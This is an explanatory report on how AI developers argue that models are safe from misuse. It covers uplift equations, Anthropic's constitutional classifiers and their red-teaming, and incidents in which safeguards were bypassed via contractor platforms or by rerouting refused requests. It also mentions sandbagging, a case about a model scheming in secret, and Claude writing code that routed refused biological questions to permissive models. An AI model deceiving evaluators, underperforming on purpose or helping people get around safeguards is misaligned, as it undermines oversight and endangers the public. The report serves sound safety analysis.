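| a | Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected harm from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
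| f(t) | How commonly people spend a time t on an attempt | Expert judgement |
| n(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Expert judgement |
| u(t) | Chance of success after time t with the AI model and no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time spent evading the safeguards to get r answers | Red-teaming |

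The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages this chance over all attempts, giving more weight to the lengths of attempt that are more common. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded model and subtracts the expected harm without any model, for which p(t) is n(t). (The published equation for the second quantity has u(t) in place of n(t), which the definitions show to be a misprint.) The difference is the uplift.

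One more equation is needed to find s(t), the chance of success with the safeguarded model:

s(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so that 90 requests take 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would have had after 30 days with an unprotected model. In this risk model, safeguards delay access to dangerous answers but never block it completely, so they reduce harm only because some people give up before getting the answers.

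Taken literally, the equation can make strong safeguards look better than they are. If evading them takes long enough, s(t) falls below n(t), as though the AI model were preventing attacks. But a frustrated novice would carry on without the model, so a developer should not let its estimate of s(t) fall below n(t).

The calculation rests on six assumptions, including that each attempt is independent, that the AI model affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

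### An illustration with round numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, and a successful attempt would kill 1,000 people. In 60% of attempts the novice gives up after one month, in 30% after three months, and in 10% after nine months. The safeguards triple the time everything takes, so a novice achieves as much in nine months with the safeguarded model as in three months with an unprotected one.

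| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no AI model | Chance of success, unprotected model | Chance of success, safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three months | 30% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Nine months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 10 | 160 | 20 |

The last row is the average chance of success multiplied by 20 attempts and 1,000 deaths per successful attack. The unprotected model would add 150 expected deaths a year, and the safeguarded model adds 10. Ten expected deaths a year is equivalent to one successful attack per century, on average, that kills 1,000 people.

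If the developer's threshold were 15 added deaths a year, it could release the safeguarded model. But if there were really 40 attempts a year, the model would add 20 deaths and the developer could not release it. Red-teaming cannot show how many attempts there would be, because it measures only how long evasion takes.

### Keeping the estimate current after release

Far more people look for ways around the safeguards once a model is public, and they may share what they find. The developer therefore continues red-teaming after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer must correct the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

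Clymer and colleagues test whether a month is soon enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because even a novice with free access to the model needs time to make progress. In the invented figures above, too, a novice who starts when the safeguards fail has no chance of success within a month.

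The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. This is doubtful, since a well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise not have tried. The one-month limit is also an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need. The argument does not work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also expect difficulty where there are many routes to harm, because it is hard to write a set of requests that represents them all.

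The same equations can account for protections outside the company. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Such measures reduce the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds or the harm it does, but they do not make the safeguards harder to evade.

### The simpler argument from inability

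A developer does not need any of this if its model cannot provide dangerous help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that a model lacks this ability for cyberattacks. The developer first identifies the ways its model could cause serious harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. For example, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest cases, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

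The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real activity, such as puzzles that require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Finally, it measures whether the model raises the non-expert's performance to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. If the model does not, and the tasks are a good substitute for real attacks, the developer concludes that the model poses no unacceptable risk of this kind.

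Each step can fail. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. They may also make too little effort to bring out its full ability, for example with better tools or further training, which can greatly improve its performance. In principle a model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody can write a test in advance for new kinds of attack, so the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the case and take the model offline if necessary.

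The inability argument does not depend on safeguards. If the model really cannot help, a jailbreak gains the attacker nothing. But the argument weakens as models improve, even before it becomes false, because moderate test errors that would not matter for a model far below the danger level can change the conclusion for one just below it. This kind of uncertainty led to the stronger biological safeguards of 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats inability as one kind of safety case and requires explicit protections once a model has dangerous capabilities.

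### The inputs nobody can measure

Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical risk threshold. They argue that tying test results to one would suggest a rigour the field does not yet have. Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

The objection is strongest for the number of attempts, the harm per success and how long people would persist. Very few people have tried to cause harm on this scale, and those planning it do not answer surveys. The chances of success are easier to study, at least in part. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call for more uplift experiments with human participants. Even a good experiment will be somewhat unrealistic, because volunteers do not have a real attacker's motives or constraints.

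However, some uses of the model do not require every input to be right. In the illustration, the safeguards prevent 140 of the 150 added deaths, or 93%. The share still depends on how long people persist, but it is the same whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000, and whether a success kills 100 people or 10,000, because both numbers cancel out. A developer can therefore compare two sets of safeguards with more confidence than it can judge whether either one is good enough.

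The baseline is also a problem. Clymer and colleagues compare the safeguarded model with a world in which the developer has released no assistant, but that world may still contain other companies' assistants. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), their safeguards vary so much that an attacker blocked by one model might turn to another. If a developer counts a poorly protected rival among the existing tools, n(t) rises and the developer's own model appears to add less danger. This is the problem noted earlier with models that each add only a little danger.

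### Red-teamers and real attackers

The only input that comes directly from red-teaming is E(r), the time spent on evasion. It is meaningful only if the red-teamers are at least as good at evasion as the people they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to hire contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors may not own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Because red-teamers can pick the easiest requests first, while a real attacker needs answers in a particular order, the test should overstate how quickly a novice would get useful help.

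These rules make a typical red-teamer better than a typical novice. But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone more talented has posted online. A red team of a few dozen people, however skilled, may miss a jailbreak that thousands of users would eventually find. This is the main reason to continue the test after release and let red-teamers search for jailbreaks that others have shared or are selling. In the real red-teaming results described in the next section, the time attackers needed varied widely.

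The requests can also be unrepresentative. Showing red-teamers the real requests may be too dangerous, so the developer substitutes safer ones. The developer then has to show that it trained the safeguards to block the substitutes no more strictly than the real requests.

### How much confidence the argument can bear

A safety case with many claims can be wrong in many places. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how this affects confidence in a small part of the cyber template, which concerns whether a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The conclusion depends on seven components: a claim about each of three steps, and the assumptions that connect these claims to the evidence and to the conclusion. If all seven must hold and they are independent, their probabilities multiply,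 so the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With lower figures, chosen for illustration, this method gave 20% confidence in the conclusion. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gave zero.

The misuse case has eleven claims at its lowest level. If a developer were 95% sure of each, and the claims were independent, it would be only 57% sure that all of them were true (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57).

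One problem with this arithmetic is that every claim a developer adds lowers the total, so a careful case that states its assumptions scores worse than a careless one that leaves them out. Barrett and colleagues point this out, and add that two different lines of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence in it. In the misuse case, one false claim also doesn't necessarily push the risk over the threshold, because conservative estimates elsewhere leave a margin. For example, the conclusion may still hold if the developer has overestimated how well its red-teamers represent attackers but has also overestimated the number of attempts.

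These replies show that the 57% figure is unreliable, but they do not provide a better one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is hard to quantify confidence reliably, and leave open whether anyone can reach the very high confidence needed for catastrophic risks. They still recommend the exercise, because looking for doubts improves the case and shows which doubts to address first.

### Safety at release and safety by design

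*Clear, Compelling Arguments* comes from specialists in safety engineering, who object that AI researchers have adopted the name of the safety case but not much of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Much of the work on AI, by contrast, concerns a finished model shortly before release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in testing. They call the likely result of starting so late "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made.

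The criticism applies to part of the misuse case. The developer keeps testing after release and commits to act on the results, but the argument starts with a model that already has the dangerous ability. It doesn't cover whether the developer should have filtered the training data or built a different model. Feakins and colleagues would start with that question, since safety engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to contain it.

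They also recommend a different standard for when to stop reducing risk. British safety law requires companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A named person then accepts the remaining risk. Under the fixed threshold in the misuse case, a developer whose model adds 10 deaths a year has met its objective if the limit is 15. Under the British principle, it would still have to adopt a cheap measure that reduced the figure to 5. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to keep reducing risk below the threshold, but their argument does not depend on it.

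### Whether a developer can persuade itself

The developer in the misuse case chooses the threshold, the experts, the requests and the red team. If the first estimate is too high, the developer can improve the safeguards, but it can also find reasons to revise the inputs. Nobody can observe several of these inputs, so a sufficiently motivated developer could probably produce a safety case for almost any model.

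Ryan Greenblatt makes a related objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose researchers also worked on the misuse case. He argues that people who set out to write a safety case start looking for reasons why a model is safe, especially if their company would release the model anyway and wants to look good. He would prefer companies to publish the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble this proposal in some ways, though Anthropic also uses them to argue for a conclusion.

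Greenblatt considers a counterargument about the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is scarce, and companies can avoid looking for more. If a company has to argue for safety and fails, the natural conclusion is that it should stop. If it only has to report what it knows, the lack of evidence looks like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. He would include a safety case in the wider report, where others could criticise it. One reader replied that the document's title would make little difference to what employees dared to write. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies mainly to cases written at the end.

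Writing the argument down at least lets others attack it. Google DeepMind argued in a published inability case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It claimed that a model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried to prove the case wrong. They found real accidents in which people caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million in under an hour. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both incidents, a single change got past ordinary controls.

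These accidents undermine the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, though they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it as research. They praised the company for publishing it and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

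The review took six people about four person-months, with little access to the company. The reviewers had to work out for themselves what the system included, who would use it and how it might cause harm. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

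## Classifiers that block help with biological weapons

Anthropic has run classifiers that block help with biological weapons since May 2025. They are the best-documented real counterpart to the safeguards in the misuse case. Anthropic has published how they work, how long paid attackers took to defeat several versions, how much computing they use, and how many requests they wrongly refuse. It has also disclosed that for eleven months the classifiers did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors.

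### Rules and training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, which starts from a "constitution" that lists in ordinary language the kinds of content to allow and to block. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the constitution allows explanations of school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories are essential because a classifier trained only on blocked content would block too many innocent questions.

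A language model with no refusal training then writes requests in every category and answers them. The researchers translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless material collected from contractors. They can therefore build a large set of labelled examples without waiting for real attackers to supply any. To cover a new threat, they add a category to the constitution and generate more examples.

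### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The answer classifier cannot wait for the model to finish, because users see the words as they appear. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on complete answers labelled harmful or harmless, but made it predict the label after every token. For an answer of T tokens, the training minimises

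λL + Σ B(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1 to T

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₖ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after k tokens. B is a penalty that grows as pₖ moves away from y. L is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much it counts. Because the sum includes the early tokens, the classifier does better if it recognises a harmful answer near the beginning.

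In use, the service stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the scores after four successive words are 0.02, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.93. The user sees only the first three words. A lower threshold would stop harmful answers sooner but also interrupt more harmless ones.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that a detailed answer should contain. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours, and probably about 4,700. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required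 roughly the full detail, nobody got more than six answered.

Six out of ten is more or less reassuring depending on how a model would contribute to an attack. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with the great majority of steps, because they could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. On that view, a partial jailbreak is of little use. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, and that a single exchange could then make a substantial difference. The bounty was a much better test of whether a jailbreak could help with most steps than of whether it could help with one or a few.

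A software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had detected harmful answers, which made it appear that one attacker had found a universal jailbreak.

The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. The researchers then trained a cheaper version to block information about chemical weapons, and tested it with types of automated attack they had excluded from its training. The classifiers raised the share of attacks refused from 14% to more than 95%. They also added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of computing. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype rather than this version, so the study did not show that one system was both practical and resistant to skilled attackers.

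### The 2026 redesign

Further testing showed that some harmful answers look innocent to a classifier that can't see the request, which is a weakness of using separate classifiers for requests and answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request as the model writes. They then looked for ways to reduce the computing power it needed.

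An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
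| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.19 |

The exchange classifier seems to have halved the rate, but that estimate rests on only two vulnerabilities. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The two-stage result makes it more likely that the improvement is real, although the researchers had changed the questions and the payments by then. Attackers also took longer to find the worst failures, in which all eight questions were answered at half detail. They found four such attacks on the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

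The two-stage system saves money by running a small classifier on every exchange and passing only about 10% to a larger one, which costs about three times as much to run. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues found that saving in linear probes. While a model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score z, which it converts into a probability of harm:

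p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Scoring tokens from the model's activations takes almost no extra computing, because the model has already produced them. But a single odd token can get a high score by accident, so the researchers average the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens during training. If four tokens score −4, −4, 6 and −4, the third alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, while the average of −1.5 gives 18%.

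The final system screens everything with a probe, then uses a probe combined with a separate classifier to judge whatever the first stage flags. The combination worked better than either alone, apparently because the two detect different signs of harm, so they make the same mistakes less often than two classifiers that read the same text in the same way.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours testing the final system, but none got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of any version and used about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier. If the older pair still added about 24% to the total computation, the new system would add roughly 1%. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged one in 2,000 exchanges. The 2025 system had refused about one in 260.

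Even this low rate produces many false alarms on a popular service. The system would flag about 5,000 of every 10 million exchanges. If ten of those flagged exchanges came from people planning an attack, the other 99.8% would come from people who were not. Wrongly blocking one answer does little harm, but banning an account would require stronger evidence.

A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that weaken the answers less.

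### Monitoring, exemptions and repair

In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic set out how slower monitoring and rapid repair would support the classifiers. A small model would first scan stored conversations and send anything suspicious to a stronger one. If monitoring or a bug bounty revealed a new jailbreak, engineers would retrain the classifiers on it and test them before deploying them. Until then, they could change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. Human reviewers would decide doubtful cases.

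Anthropic's repairs take days or weeks, compared with the daily retraining in the misuse case. That may still be fast enough if a novice needs months to make progress, as the simulation in that case assumes, but it's less reassuring if an attacker needs only one answer.

The slower layers work only if the service keeps records. Anthropic has agreed not to store some customers' exchanges, so nobody can later search them for a pattern. Anthropic reviewed its retention rules in March 2026, and in May it described a major project to improve them for certain future models, for safety reasons.

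Exempting vetted users also creates traffic that the blocking classifiers do not check. The safety of this arrangement depends on the company knowing exactly which traffic is exempt.

### Automated attacks compared with the bug bounties

Anthropic ran bug bounties against its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It then built an automated red-teaming system and tested it on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 comparisons in total. On 19 October, the company reported that the system had beaten the best human entry in 23 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

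A developer with such a tool can test each new classifier before release and fix weaknesses it would otherwise learn about months later. But if an attacker could build or obtain a similar system, the misuse case's estimates of how long skilled people take to evade the safeguards would be too high. Anthropic did not say how much its system cost or how much skill it took to build, so it is hard to judge how soon a novice could have one.

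The announcement compares the system with people but gives no absolute scores, so beating the best human entry could mean extracting a complete set of dangerous answers or only slightly improving on a poor result. Anthropic judged that the automated findings were more substantial overall than those of the bounties. It had set this test in its roadmap, so it declared the goal met.

Outside experts, including the UK's AI Security Institute, have continued to find weaknesses that Anthropic's own programmes missed. The company says it will keep its protections rigorous but cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

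### Eleven months without classifiers

All these tests measure how hard it is to get past a classifier that is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and judge their answers to help train them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's coverage of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

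The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged exchanges, two layers that were supposed to catch each other's failures, so no flagged exchanges reached reviewers. Anthropic could not discover the problem through its normal monitoring and later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic also could not rely on knowing who the contractors were, because outside vendors had hired and vetted them. It found that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, including in red-teaming.

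Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

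That conclusion is plausible, since few people want to make such weapons and fewer still would take a data-labelling job to do it. But the review could find only what Sonnet 5 flagged, and the published figures do not show how many harmful conversations the model would have missed. A red-teaming job was also the best cover for someone with bad intentions, because asking forbidden questions was the work. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If 35 had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about one time in twenty.

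Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, which it wrote while the gap was open. In its August report, the company raised its rating of the February risk from biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". It had found no victims or plots, but the earlier rating had assumed a protection that was missing for tens of thousands of people. Anthropic added that discovering the gap implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

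The gap contradicted the misuse case's claim that the safeguards would stay in place. Red-teaming the classifiers does not test that claim. To support it, a developer would have to list every route to the model and regularly send a forbidden request through each one to see whether the service blocks it.

### The misused API key

In April 2026 an outsider warned Anthropic about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model, and had used it for work nobody had assigned them. The key gave them access to several models, including, for about two weeks, Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. The biological classifiers were not blocking anything on this route.

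Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, but the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data. Anthropic examined the logs and rated the risk as low. Mowshowitz agrees that a weapons plot was unlikely and would worry more that the contractors had collected the model's answers to train a competing model.

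Mowshowitz concludes from the two incidents that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them without a jailbreak. Better classifiers would not have helped in either case. Both bypasses were through platforms for contractors, while the bounties concentrated on the access that customers use.

### How much the models help novices

The harm from these failures depends on how much an unprotected model would help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people to do a set of biology tasks, 76 with the internet and 77 with AI models. Most were undergraduates, and 84% scored in the bottom third of a scale of biology experience. The trial ran for 39 sessions. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as not having completed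 the tasks.

Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

This is better evidence than a written test of biological knowledge, because the participants had to do the work with their hands. It suggests that practical skill was a serious obstacle that the models of the time did little to remove. But a trial of this size can miss moderate effects. If about half the participants succeeded at a task, only a difference of around 16 percentage points or more between the groups would be statistically significant. An attacker might also persist longer than a volunteer, and models have improved considerably since the trial.

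Anthropic no longer relies on its models' inability to help. Its 2025 models were far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but the company says it cannot give the same assurance about its current ones. It has restricted a much wider range of biological questions on some newer models, including Claude Fable 5. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that evaluators miss when they test either one alone.

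Anthropic's August report roughly estimated the risk of the most severe scenario, in which a well-resourced group creates a weapon far worse than COVID-19. As Mowshowitz relays it, the company put the chance that a given group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz reports. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 400, so the estimate gives reason to take the risk seriously but is too imprecise to determine how strict a classifier should be.

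### Scientists who evaded the controls

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. In all five cases, the scientists had evaded Anthropic's limits on which countries may use its models. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

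| Research | What the classifiers did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests that Anthropic investigated | Later, editorial help with research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, from older and weaker models |
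| How pox viruses disable the immune system | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour, from Claude Opus 5 |
| A catalogue of venoms, and software to design new ones | Largely did not block it | Help developing both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not block it | Help with the research and with progress reports |

The first two cases suggest that the classifiers work on the subjects Anthropic designed them for. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with models too weak to do expert biology. Anthropic estimates that a stronger model would have helped considerably more.

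In the other three cases, the classifiers allowed the work by design. Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts whose work also had medical uses. The venom project, for example, was meant to find painkillers, though its catalogue could also help someone design a paralysing agent. A classifier often cannot determine why a person is asking. Blocking everything on these subjects would obstruct much legitimate medicine, and allowing everything would help some people who shouldn't be helped. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. This inference is reasonable, although it would be difficult to vet scientists in a state programme, some of whom may not know its purpose.

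The chikungunya case also shows the limits of banning accounts. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and notified other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and then changed the platform so that biological questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

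The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity. Anthropic itself says the cases do not show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent, but that scientists linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls for research with possible military uses. In one 30-day period, it found about 35 research efforts connected to such states, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic chose the five cases, or its judgement of how much Claude helped.

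### OpenAI and Google

The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify when a model needs stronger protection against biological misuse, but not how many hours an attacker would need to bypass the safeguards or how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Anthropic wrote in September that other companies had taken "analogous steps" in releasing their models' most advanced biological abilities, but it did not compare how well those steps worked.

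The gap in disclosure is larger for failures of safeguards. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic said it had disclosed the contractor gap partly so that other developers would look for the same fault. It also believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own service for biological weapons. When Claude refused a request, the chikungunya platform's software sent it to models that would answer, so the operator had evidently compared how different models responded.

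## Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same weights with different safeguards

Switching between models can also protect against misuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered a single model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but an older, weaker model usually answers requests about hacking or biology. Only vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5, which lets them send some of those requests to the stronger model.

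### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first kept models of this class from the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The company attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so removing them would probably have made the model worse at ordinary programming.

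Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a model with similar abilities.

By late May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them, which limits the value of a head start. In June, the company invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

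### The evidence on the danger

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

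The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

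The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers gave it access and told it to attack. Mythos 5 later took over one simulated company network in six of ten attempts. No model the institute tested has completed an attack on a similar network with some basic defences, and neither network had human defenders. The results therefore support concern about small, poorly protected networks more than about well-defended ones.

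### One model, two services

In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair confirms that they share weights. The table compares the model's capabilities with the safeguards off to those of Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over from Fable 5.

| Model | Attempts that produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser's code | Average share of steps towards a full exploit on ExploitBench |
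|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 40% |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 69% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 78% |

Fable 5 has classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building advanced AI models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. The cybersecurity safeguard uses the same two-stage design as the biological classifiers.

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then answers and the user sees a notice. For companies that use the API, the service blocks the request and gives a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. When Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offers almost exactly the same hacking ability as Opus 4.8.

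The safeguard against building AI models worked differently at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the first version a serious mistake. Anthropic corrected it within 48 hours after heavy criticism, and the safeguard now also routes requests to an Opus model.

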